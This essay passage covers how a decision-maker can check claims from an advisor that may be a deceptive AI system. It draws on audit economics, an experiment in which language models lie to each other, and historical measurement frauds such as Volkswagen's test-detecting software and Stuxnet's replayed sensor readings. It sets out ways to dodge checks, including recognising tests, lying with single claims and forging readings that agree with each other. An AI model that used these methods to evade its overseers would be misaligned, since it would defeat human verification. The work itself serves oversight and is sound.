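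An AI system may give up almost nothing by behaving well during a test. In this model, the useful testing rate would then be close to zero, which supports METR's worry that a clean record may mean only that a system has learned to avoid detection. The result matters less where imitating good behavior does some good itself, as when an owner maintains a dam properly for 17 years just to pass a test.

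### How large the penalty has to be

The basic arithmetic of audits is simple. Lying does not pay if

*p* × *L* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from the lie. If a lie is worth $1 million to the advisor and the penalty is $25 million, any chance of detection above 4% is enough.

The chance of detection is usually much lower than the share of reports the minister audits. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) describes a scheme for AI agents in which a checker audits some messages at random and then examines a random sample of the claims in each. Suppose the minister audits half of the advisor's reports and checks two of the twenty claims in each. A single false claim then has a 5% chance of being checked, which is just enough to deter the lie. If her checks recognise only half of the false claims they examine, the chance of detection falls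 to 2.5%, which is too low to deter it. An advisor that can get nine out of ten false claims past her checks faces a 10% chance of detection even if she examines every claim.

Asking for detail helps expose a lie, because a lie that needs four false claims to support it has an 18% chance that at least one of them is in the sample that gets checked. An advisor will prefer lies that need only one false claim, so the minister should distrust a conclusion that rests on a single claim.

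She could also raise the penalty, which costs less than more audits, but honest advisors would sometimes have to pay it too. If one honest report in 200 fails an audit by mistake, a $25 million penalty costs an honest advisor $125,000 per report on average. The honest advisor may respond by hedging everything it says. She also has to keep auditing after years of clean reports, when auditing seems a waste of money. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, a regulator who can commit to a plan keeps testing at the same rate even when she is almost certain of the answer.

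The chance of being caught does little to deter an advisor when a single successful lie would be decisive. If a false warning would start a war, or a false account would give the advisor control of an organisation, the gain may exceed any possible penalty, and there may be nobody left to impose one. A check can then help only by stopping the lie before the minister acts, and a 5% chance of detection would stop about one such lie in twenty.

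Deterrence also fails if the minister can't punish the advisor, because an advisor caught lying is then no worse off than if it hadn't lied. A human advisor can lose money, a licence or their freedom. The operators of an AI system can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off, but whether this deters it depends on what it is trying to achieve, and nobody can reliably find that out. The threat is weaker if the operators already plan to replace the system next month. A fine on the developer gives the company a reason to train its systems more carefully, but the company doesn't choose each statement the systems make. Losing the minister's trust is a penalty only for an advisor that expects to need it again.

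### An experiment with language models

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested how language models behave when a listener can check only part of what they say. In their game, MixTalk, one model, the sender, plays a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. The sender is given 12 or 24 facts about the case and writes a message to a second model, the receiver. Only half of the facts can be checked at all, and the receiver has a limit of two to eight checks and loses points for each one it makes. It then estimates every fact.

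The receiver scores points for accuracy. The sender also scores points for accuracy on some facts, but on others it scores more when the receiver's estimate is higher. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of the sender's claims, the sender's score for persuasion in that round drops to zero. Five models played both roles against each other.

Models that did well as senders mostly did poorly as receivers, and vice versa. Kimi K2 Thinking did best as a sender in the small games by lying aggressively, but it did worse in the large games, where receivers caught it more often. As a receiver, GPT-4.1 mini estimated the facts about as accurately as its rivals, but it spent so much on checks that its average score in the small games was negative.

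Mahmud and colleagues then changed the rules for one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When they removed all checks and made claims free, the sender lied much more about both checkable facts, which they call *fabrication*, and uncheckable ones, which they call *exaggeration*. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about any fact the sender mentioned, fabrication largely stopped, but the sender left out more unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule and least accurate without checks.

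The team also tried to make Grok a better receiver. They told it how often the tournament's most successful receivers had checked each fact, and limited its spending on checks to 25% more than theirs. To measure the result, they took the gap between a receiver's score and the best score any receiver achieved in the same round, and averaged it over the rounds against each sender. The receiver's *regret* is the largest of these averages. In the large games, Grok's regret fell by 23.6% and its average score rose by 6.5%. In the small games, the changes were only 5.1% and 0.8%.

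Most of the gain came from spending less on checks, though Mahmud and colleagues present it as greater robustness to persuasion. They also reused the senders' old messages, so no sender could exploit the receiver's new habits. Because they instructed the senders to maximise their scores, the experiment can't show how often these models would lie without such a goal.

### Choosing among true facts

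Checking each statement doesn't expose a misleading selection of true statements, and the policy makers in the tobacco model were too naive to suspect one. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) considers a listener who knows exactly what the advisor is trying to do.

The advisor in this model has many true observations, scattered around the real value, and can pass on only one. If it wants a slightly higher decision than the listener does, it is tempted to pick a higher observation. The listener expects this and adjusts for it, so the advisor has to pick an even higher one to offset her adjustment. An advisor with many observations ends up sending something close to its most extreme one, even when the difference in aims is small. The listener's adjustment is right on average, but extreme observations vary a lot, so she remains unsure of the real value,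 even though the advisor almost certainly had an observation that would have shown her almost exactly what it was.

When extreme observations are common enough, the minister may do better with a poorly informed advisor who shares her aims than with an expert who doesn't. For example, a surveyor who shares her aims and has three readings might be more useful to her than an AI system that has three thousand but different aims.

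The problem disappears if the advisor can commit, before it sees the observations, to a rule for choosing which one to send, because it then sends the most representative one. The minister can get some of this benefit by naming the gauge and the date before the reading exists.

### When cheaper checks leave people knowing less

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) notes that an advisor who has to make verifiable statements can end up better or worse off than with cheap talk, where statements can't be verified, depending on what the advisor and the listener want. Less obviously, making statements easier to check could leave the listener worse off.

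In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) study a sender who pays to publish evidence and listeners who can then pay to find out the truth for themselves. When checking becomes cheaper for the listeners, the sender may publish less and leave them to find out the truth. In an invented example, an advisor's published survey settles a question 60% of the time, and a minister independently checks for herself 10% of the time, so she learns the truth in 64% of cases. If cheaper checks lead her to check 40% of the time but the advisor stops publishing, she learns the truth in only 40% of cases.

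In part of their model, cheaper checks leave every type of listener less informed and worse off, and the sender loses too. This happens only for some combinations of costs, and models with other assumptions find that cheaper checks help listeners. Still, the minister can't tell from the number of inspections whether she knows more than before. When she buys better instruments, she should also require the advisor to keep publishing what it already published.

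### What the decision-maker already knows

If the minister has some evidence of her own, the advisor has to consider that it might contradict a lie. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023), in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, give an example in which her evidence helps the advisor as well. In terms of the dam, suppose it has either leaks or a weak base, with equal probability. The minister will pay for the matching repair if she is at least 60% sure of the fault, and otherwise does nothing. The advisor knows which fault the dam has, but in either case gains 4 from a repair to the base, 3 from a repair to the leaks and 1 if she does nothing.

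Without communication, she does nothing and the advisor gets 1. With cheap talk, the advisor can get 3. It reports a weak base whenever there is one, and also in two-thirds of the cases where the real fault is leaks. That report leaves her exactly 60% sure that the base is weak, and she acts on it two times out of three.

Now suppose she has evidence that the advisor can't see and that is right 60% of the time. In the equilibrium that Arieli and colleagues describe, the advisor falsely reports a weak base in only 44% of the cases where leaks are the fault, yet its average gain rises to about 3.17. When the base really is weak, her evidence usually supports the report, so she is more willing to pay for the repair.

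Private evidence can also disrupt communication. Suppose the minister has another option that the advisor likes least, such as closing the site, and would choose it if she were at least 80% sure that the fault was leaks. Even very weak private evidence then rules out the equilibrium worth 3 to the advisor, although others may remain possible. Arieli and colleagues report that in most earlier models, a better-informed listener hears less from the advisor. If her own information is accurate enough, the advisor may say nothing useful even when their interests are close. But Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, describes a model by Joel Watson in which an advisor can be fully truthful because the listener's information is related to the advisor's and will probably lead her to a decision the advisor likes.

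The minister can sometimes avoid this trade-off by controlling what the advisor knows about her information. Jain and Roy imagine a company whose regional manager always wants a bigger factory than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. In one of their examples, if headquarters publishes a forecast of weak demand, the manager's advice can credibly distinguish five levels of local conditions. If it publishes a forecast of strong demand, it learns nothing from the advice. Headquarters does better to publish a vaguer forecast and keep the detailed figures for deciding how much to build, because the manager's incentives depend only on what the manager has seen.

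## Physical experiments and instrument readings

People often see measurement as the best protection against a clever liar, because even a persuasive argument cannot change the water pressure in an embankment. Experiments deserve much of that trust, but a single reading deserves less because a faker can interfere at any step in the measurement.

### Why experiments are hard to fake

In an experiment, the checker changes something and watches what follows. The minister could make the advisor write down how far the pressure at each gauge should fall if the pond behind her dam drops by two metres, then have the operators lower it. If the advisor has been inventing readings, it must also invent a believable response to the change, and a surveyor with a tape measure might contradict it.

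The prediction has to come before the experiment because a clever advisor can explain almost any result afterwards. In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the Academy of Sciences with a theory that light is a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, favoured the rival theory that light consists of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot in the middle, which seemed absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and saw the spot. Fresnel had not chosen the test, and a sceptic had derived the prediction before anyone looked. In the odds formula, *f* was tiny, because a false theory could have passed only by extraordinary luck.

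Readings are also harder to fabricate if the checker can change the experiment without announcing it. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, "N-rays", which observers detected as a slight brightening of a faint glow. Other scientists soon saw it too. Robert Wood, another physicist, visited Blondlot's laboratory the next year and, by his own account, secretly removed the prism that was supposed to bend the rays. The readings continued as before, although without the prism there should have been nothing to measure. Blondlot seems to have been sincere, but the same test would have exposed a deliberate fraud equally well.

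The other main protection is replication by someone else, ideally someone motivated to prove the result wrong. Its value depends on how easy the experiment is to repeat. Suppose that 80% of laboratories would reproduce a real effect and 5% would appear to reproduce a false one (the numbers are invented). If three independent laboratories all fail, the odds that the effect is real drop from even to about 1 in 100. But if vague instructions or delicate work mean that only 20% would reproduce a real effect, even ten failures leave a 15% chance that it is real.

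From 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published a run of spectacular results on tiny transistors. Other groups spent a great deal of time and money failing to reproduce them, but many assumed that he was better at making the samples. In 2002 other physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical random noise, which should never repeat exactly. An investigating committee found that he had fabricated or manipulated data, kept no proper notebooks and deleted most of his original files. An AI advisor far more skilled than anyone else would have the same excuse for failed replications, so the minister should insist on instructions that a competent opponent can follow.

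### The sensor: a warm evening at Charles de Gaulle airport

The official temperature of a capital city looks hard to fake. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, ran daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. It settled them using a thermometer that Météo-France, the national weather agency, keeps at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On 6 April 2026, after an afternoon at around 18°C, the temperature reading from a French weather sensor jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. and then fell back. A Polymarket user who had bet on 22°C won $14,000, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026).

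It happened again nine days later, on 15 April. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* reports that the temperature had reached 18.8°C and begun to fall when it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's highest reading. The two days' contracts drew about $1.4 million in bets, each with more than double the usual volume.

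Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) adds that no neighbouring station recorded a similar change on either day. It also reports that Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found a trader who had bet shortly before the second jump and multiplied the stake by 180. If this was the same trader, the stake was only about $120.

Anyone who received only the daily maximum of 22°C would have had no reason to doubt it. Météo-France's *Fiche climatologique* for the station gives an average April maximum of 15.8°C and a record of 28.6°C, so 22°C is warm but unremarkable. The reading looked wrong because the temperature rose so fast, and in only one place.

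Warming air by five degrees without changing its water content lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. The drop in humidity therefore suggests that the air around the station really was warm, and that nobody had merely changed a number in a computer. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-data company, thought the most likely cause was a heating device near the sensor. Members of an amateur weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed this. If they were right, the thermometer accurately measured air that had been artificially heated.

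The betting rule also made tampering easier because it used the daily maximum, which depends on a single moment. A few minutes of warm air were enough to raise that maximum by about three degrees. Heating a sensor by five degrees for a quarter of an hour would raise the day's average by only about 0.05 degrees.

Several people independently noticed the anomaly. Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, flagged both jumps to Météo-France, and traders questioned the results. Hallali spotted the anomaly because his company certifies insurance policies at the airport that pay out automatically in certain weather conditions. Technicians then inspected the station, and Météo-France complained to the airport police, citing "physical findings on one of our instruments", according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*. Pilots and air traffic controllers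 use the same readings, so the tampering could have endangered aircraft.

On 19 April Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at another airport, Le Bourget, but critics pointed out that the bets still depended on a single source. Polymarket did not reverse the payouts. Allyn (2026) reports that the bet took place on its unregulated overseas exchange.

The official investigation has made little public so far. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator, says that the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an inquiry on 4 May and assigned it to a specialist police office. The regulator noted that Polymarket had no system to verify the identity of its French and European users, and on 16 July it ordered internet providers to block the site. On 21 August, Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la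 politique* (2026) still described the tampering as presumed and mentioned no suspect. Polymarket was contesting the ban.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts that gamblers betting on temperatures in the 1920s offered American weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record. Bribery corrupts the record after the instrument is read, while a heater changes the reading itself, but the motive is the same. An instrument can have a history of accurate readings simply because nobody has yet gained anything by manipulating them.

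Kalshi, a rival betting site, announced in August that it would verify some weather bets with data from The Weather Company. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes weather as something people have very little control over. That is true of the weather over Paris, but people have much more control over the air around one thermometer.

### The sample: gold from Busang

A laboratory can analyse only the samples it is sent. In the mid-1990s Bre-X, a small Canadian company, reported ever larger amounts of gold at Busang, in the Indonesian part of Borneo. Its workers drilled out long cylinders of rock, crushed them and sent samples to an outside laboratory. The laboratory measured the gold correctly, but somebody had added it to the samples before they arrived.

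An engineering firm used the results to calculate that Busang held about 71 million ounces of gold, and investors at one point valued Bre-X at about C$6 billion. Because the firm started from the same samples, its estimate was a check only on the arithmetic, though it looked like independent confirmation.

Mining companies usually saw each core in half lengthwise and keep one half so that others can repeat the analysis. Bre-X crushed almost all of its core, which left very little to retest. In early 1997 Freeport-McMoRan, an American mining company that planned to join the project, drilled its own holes beside some of Bre-X's and found hardly any gold. Bre-X then hired Strathcona Mineral Services, a consulting firm, which drilled more holes and concluded in May that someone had tampered with thousands of samples. Under a microscope, many of the gold grains had the rounded shape of river gold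 rather than the shape of gold from solid rock.

Freeport's check worked because it used new samples from the ground. A second laboratory would be of little use to the minister if the advisor's crew collected the soil for both. She should choose where to drill and have her own people carry the samples away.

### The device that recognises a test: Volkswagen

American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a driving pattern they had published. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed because their software could detect a test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road.

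The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed this fraud by accident. It expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and hired a team at West Virginia University to measure them. In 2013 the team put portable equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the standard when tested on rollers at California's regulator. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair, but California tested them again and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its models for the next year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

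The laboratory's instruments were far more precise than the equipment in the back of the car. Hills, wind and traffic also affect a road test, so a clean car might sometimes fail it. But a dirty car was much less likely to pass, because the software could not treat the drive as a test. The minister should usually accept the less precise instrument, since it slightly lowers the chance that a clean car passes (*t*) and may greatly lower the chance that a dirty car passes (*f*).

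Volkswagen's engineers knew the test in advance because regulators had published it. Publishing it made cars comparable and gave manufacturers a fair target. Unpredictable tests, like the random challenges described earlier, give up some of that fairness. They also have to resemble normal use closely. Software that checks for rollers won't detect a road test, but an AI system that can recognise the researchers' equipment might.

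### The display: Stuxnet

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in thousands of centrifuges, tall tubes that spin at very high speed. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, damaged them while the control room showed normal operation. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, later worked out how an early version did this:

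1. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings.
2. It closed valves so that the gas pressure inside the centrifuges rose.
3. It played the recording in a loop to the operators' screens and the alarm software until the attack ended.

The sensors were accurate throughout, and the operators were not careless. They were watching a recording.

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian security company, found an unfamiliar program while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. Other specialists then spent months working out its purpose. This work, rather than a second pressure gauge, exposed the deception. International inspectors had separate evidence that something was wrong, because their cameras had recorded workers removing unusual numbers of centrifuges. But they couldn't tell the cause from the count, since centrifuges of that design often broke anyway.

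A replayed recording doesn't respond to anything. In 2009 the engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed exploiting this weakness during routine monitoring by continuously adding small random changes to a machine's controls and checking that the sensors react. If operators vary a pump's speed slightly, for example, a recording will not show the resulting change in pressure.

Making random changes to the machine would not stop every faker, because software that can see the changes and has a good model of the machine can calculate the correct response and display it. Since her advisor runs the control system, the minister would need someone outside that system to make the changes and read the result on a gauge that isn't connected to it.

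### The dataset: Surgisphere

Most evidence reaches leaders as a summary of thousands of measurements that they never see. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It reported that patients who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, or the related drug chloroquine, were more likely to die. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that said it collected hospitals' electronic records. Within days the World Health Organization (WHO) suspended the hydroxychloroquine arm of its international trial.

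The *Guardian* noticed that the study reported 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when official figures for the whole country showed only 67. Surgisphere said it had put an Asian hospital in the wrong group. More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter listing other problems, including the company's refusal to name the hospitals. The study's other authors asked for an independent audit, but Surgisphere would not hand over the full data, and they retracted the paper on 4 June. Nobody outside the company has been able to confirm that the database existed as described.

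The WHO had resumed its trial the day before. In Britain, the committee monitoring a separate trial, RECOVERY, had looked at its own patients' results and let the trial continue. RECOVERY soon reported that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. The Lancet paper was right that the drug was no cure, but it contained no usable evidence for this, and it had interrupted one of the experiments that could provide some. The British committee was better placed than the WHO's to judge the paper's alarming claim because it could check the claim against its own trial's data.

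In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a widely praised paper by one of its doctoral students. The paper claimed that an AI tool had helped more than 1,000 scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. Prominent economists had endorsed it before a computer scientist with experience of materials research questioned whether such a laboratory and its results were plausible. The economists could judge the statistics but not whether anyone had made the measurements.

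A request for a published study can also be met with one bought from a "paper mill", a business that sells authorship of low-quality or invented research. Reese Richardson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole takes about 15 years to double. Suspected articles are not proven frauds, and better detection may account for some of the rise.

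AI makes data easier to invent. In 2023, eye specialists had GPT-4 create a fake clinical trial dataset that favoured one operation over another. Two experts who screened it for the journal *Nature* found patients whose names didn't match their recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no relationship between eye measurements before and after surgery. A more capable system would probably avoid all three mistakes. This kind of screening detects numbers that don't fit together, so it works best against careless forgers.

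### When all the readings agree and are false

Power grid operators have thousands of meters, some of them faulty, and use a method called *state estimation* to work out the most likely flow of power on every line. A meter that contradicts the others stands out because the flows have to obey the laws of physics. In 2009 Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that this check can miss false readings if they are consistent with one another.

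Suppose power enters a junction on one line and leaves on two others, with no losses. The incoming flow must then equal the sum of the outgoing flows.

| Readings, in megawatts | Incoming | Outgoing A | Outgoing B | Do they add up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 100 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| One false | 100 | 70 | 40 | No |
| Two false, chosen to match | 110 | 70 | 40 | Yes |

The matching false readings describe a grid that could exist, so no consistency test can reject them. A more precise meter on line B would not expose them either.

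The defence is to protect enough meters. Protecting only the incoming one isn't enough, because a faker could report 70 and 30 on the outgoing lines, which still add up to 100. If the operator protects any two, their readings determine the third, so a false reading on the third meter would break the sum. In 2010 Rakesh Bobba and colleagues extended this to whole grids. In the standard simplified model, the operator has to protect at least as many meters as there are independent unknowns (299 for a grid with 300 substations), and choose them so that their readings together determine all the others.

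Adding unprotected meters therefore doesn't make such a lie impossible, but protecting even a smaller set limits which lies can go undetected. In practice, a meter is protected if the faker can't reach it or the line that carries its signal.

A lie is harder for the minister to catch than for the grid operator. The flows at a junction must balance exactly, but the equations for water seeping through mine waste are approximate, and the material can change from one metre to the next. An advisor can hide a small lie within that uncertainty. An embankment also has far more unknowns than anyone could measure with protected gauges.

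This also explains why redundancy exposed some frauds so easily. Whoever warmed the air at Charles de Gaulle did not tamper with the neighbouring stations, and Surgisphere's figures conflicted with a public count of deaths. A more capable advisor would be much better at predicting which comparisons people will make, but it would still need access to the neighbouring thermometers to change their readings.

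### Experiments that nobody can run

The most direct test of a dam is to overload it until it fails, but this would destroy the town it protects. Engineers can load a bridge with heavy lorries before it opens, but this shows only that the bridge can carry that load on that day.

Experiments can reproduce some slow processes quickly. Engineers can build a model of a dam at one-hundredth of its size and spin it in a large centrifuge, so that the soil behaves as if it weighed 100 times as much. The stresses inside the model then match those in the full-sized dam. Water pressure in the soil also evens out 10,000 times faster, because the time this takes depends on the square of the distance the water travels. The model can therefore reproduce thirty years of this process in about 26 hours. But rust, chemical changes and the slow creep of clay don't speed up in the same way, and somebody still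 has to supply soil that resembles the soil in the dam.

Other experiments would be unethical, such as infecting a city to test an advisor's claim about a virus, or assigning children to breathe polluted air for twenty years. Researchers instead have to compare people who happened to be exposed with people who were not. Those comparisons rely on records that other people collected, so they share the weaknesses of the Surgisphere study. They also depend on judgements about which people are alike. A dishonest advisor could more easily pick a defensible comparison that favours its claim than control the outcome of a trial.

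Even when an experiment is possible, its results may come too late. If an outbreak doubles every three days, an honest experiment that takes a month can only help with the next decision.

### Laboratories run by AI

AI systems are starting to run experiments themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had designed and tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and had cut the cost by 40%. The speed is valuable, but a system that designs the tests, directs the robots and analyses the results can influence almost every step of the experiment.

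An earlier robotic laboratory shows how an error can pass through such a chain without any dishonesty. In 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, reported that its "A-Lab" had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Software read the X-ray patterns that identify each material. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) checked the published patterns by hand and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many of the products seemed to be known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. The Berkeley team defended its main claim, that the system could make materials by itself.

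The critics could do this because the team had published genuine underlying measurements. Reanalysis wouldn't help if the laboratory had invented the patterns. Someone would then have to test the powder itself on an instrument unconnected to the laboratory, as Freeport went back to the rock at Busang. If a robotic laboratory throws its samples away, other people can check only its files.

Mining companies also slip unlabelled samples into each batch sent for testing, some of barren rock and some with a known amount of gold. If the barren rock tests high for gold, something has gone wrong. People who rely on an AI-run laboratory could do the same to catch a system that invents results or contaminates everything. The planted samples have to look exactly like the rest, because a system that recognised them would not be caught.

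### Software between the gauge and the reader

Most modern instruments give the advisor a simpler way to falsify readings. A digital pressure gauge produces an electrical signal, and software multiplies it by a calibration factor to get a pressure. If the minister's advisor maintains that software, it can lower the factor by 5%. Every reading will then be 5% too low, even though the sensor and cable work properly and the record is complete. The readings will also look consistent with one another because they are all off by the same proportion.

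Inspecting the software is little help to someone who knows less about software than the advisor does. The regulators who caught Volkswagen started by measuring the same exhaust in another way, rather than by examining the code.

The minister can cheaply check a pressure gauge at the dam by measuring the water level in an open pipe beside it. If the true pressure is 100 kilopascals, the water will rise to about 10.2 metres above the sensor. A display that is 5% too low implies a level of about 9.7 metres. A person with a weighted tape can measure that half-metre difference without any software. The pipe has to end in the same layer of soil as the gauge, and the advisor's crew must not have pumped water out of the ground around it. The minister will also need an engineer to tell her how much pressure the dam can bear.

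## Resolved forecasts and track records

The minister can learn about her dam's current state from the water level in an open pipe, but for next year she has to rely on forecasts. She can't check those yet, but she can check how the advisor's earlier forecasts turned out. An advisor can invent a reading far more easily than it can make an election or a harvest match its forecast, so a long record of correct forecasts seems to prove that it knows something.

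A track record is stronger evidence if an ignorant forecaster would be unlikely to match it. Suppose the advisor has correctly predicted every week for four years, 208 times in all, that the dam would hold. A dam with a 5% chance of failing each year would also survive four years about 81% of the time, so the record multiplies the odds that the dam is safe by only about 1.2. Ten correct predictions of which pump would break, and in which week, would be much stronger evidence of forecasting skill, provided the advisor had not caused the breakdowns through its control of the repair schedule.

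The record also has to be complete. In an old swindle, a man writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share price will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week he drops the people who got the wrong tip and splits the rest again. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct tips in a row and does not know about the other 1,023 people.

Looking only at the most successful forecasters creates a similar problem. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. In a fair market, a trader with no special knowledge has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. But millions of Americans use such sites, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, so a few big winners could just be lucky. The case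 for skill is stronger here because Preseen's AI also came third in a public tournament in the spring.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The usual way to grade probabilities goes back to Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's record is the average over all questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

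Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. The table shows what a forecaster can expect from stating various probabilities.

| Stated probability | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by stating the true probability. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster can't change, but stating *q* makes the second term zero. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, prove the same result for questions with any number of possible answers. Squaring the gap between *p* and the outcome *o* is essential. If the score were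 the gap itself and the true probability were 70%, saying 70% would score 0.42 on average and saying 100% would score 0.30, so forecasters would do best by pretending to be certain.

Squaring also means that small lies barely affect the expected score. A forecaster who believes 70% but says 60% loses only 0.01 on average. An advisor that cares only about its score will still tell the truth, but one that gains even slightly from a lower number will understate the probability.

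A forecaster can also get a good score by answering easy questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. The minister therefore has to compare forecasters on the same questions or adjust their scores for difficulty.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid examined a different standard, *calibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when he says 70%, about 20% of the days when he says 20%, and so on. Anyone who knows the true probabilities will pass this test in the long run.

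People who know very little can also be well calibrated. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a man who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster who doesn't know how often it rains can pass the calibration test, whatever the weather does, by choosing his forecasts partly at random.

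A simpler method that Foster published later shows how this works. The forecaster uses only round numbers (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and tracks how often it has rained after each.

1. If the tally for some number is already right, he says that number. Otherwise he looks for two neighbouring numbers with opposite errors. Perhaps it has rained too often on his 40% days and too seldom on his 50% days.
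2. He picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the errors.
3. If it rains, the tally for 50% improves and the tally for 40% gets worse. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so the errors can't pile up.

He can always find such a pair, because it can't rain too seldom on 0% days or too often on 100% days. If he used a fixed rule, the weather might happen to be wet whenever he said less than 50% and dry whenever he said more. The randomness protects him against such patterns.

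A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can pass many tests besides calibration. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to any test that uses only the forecasts actually made and the outcomes, and that a true expert is very likely to pass. Sandroni treated testing as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew how nature would behave could pass by reporting what he knew. The minimax theorem, a basic result about two-player games, then implies that a single randomized forecasting strategy does about as well whatever nature does.

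### What a better test costs

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, found a test that no random method can be sure of passing. The expert must submit a complete theory at the start, giving a probability for every event after every possible history. The tester can then consider what the theory would have predicted if events had gone differently, so two experts who made identical forecasts about everything that happened can get different verdicts.

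No human expert could write down such a theory. A frozen copy of an AI system comes closer to providing one, because anyone can feed it an invented history and see what it forecasts. However, the test may rarely catch a bluffer. For every random method of bluffing, some courses of events would expose the bluffer. There are many of these in a technical sense, but they may be very improbable. If the bluffer has a finite list of theories and one of them is true, he can still pass almost every time. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that a bluffer will probably fail or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they don't recommend the test.

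Choosing the test at random doesn't solve the problem either. If the tester picks from tests that use only the forecasts actually made, and the bluffer knows how likely each test is to be chosen, he can again find a way of randomizing his forecasts that will probably pass.

A contract might deter bluffers. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, assume that an expert, unlike a charlatan, can find things out. In an example based on theirs, a minister pays $45 to anyone who predicts which of two outcomes won't happen, and charges them $100 if that outcome does happen. A charlatan who thinks both are equally likely expects to lose $5, so he declines. An expert who starts with the same opinion can run a pilot study that cuts her chance of being wrong from 50% to 37.5%. She then expects to gain $7.50 before paying for the study, so she accepts if it costs less than that.

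However, a charlatan who is 60% sure of himself expects to gain $5, so he accepts too. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and repel every charlatan. If experts can't learn anything new before they report, any contract that attracts all of them also attracts all the charlatans. The approach also assumes that the forecaster minds losing money, which may not be true of an AI system.

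### Setting forecasters against each other

Comparing two forecasters looks more promising, because an ignorant forecaster can't control what a rival will say. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed multiplying together the probabilities each forecaster gave to the events that happened, and favouring the forecaster with the higher product. If one of the two knows the true probabilities, then most likely either the test favours that forecaster or the two made nearly the same forecasts.

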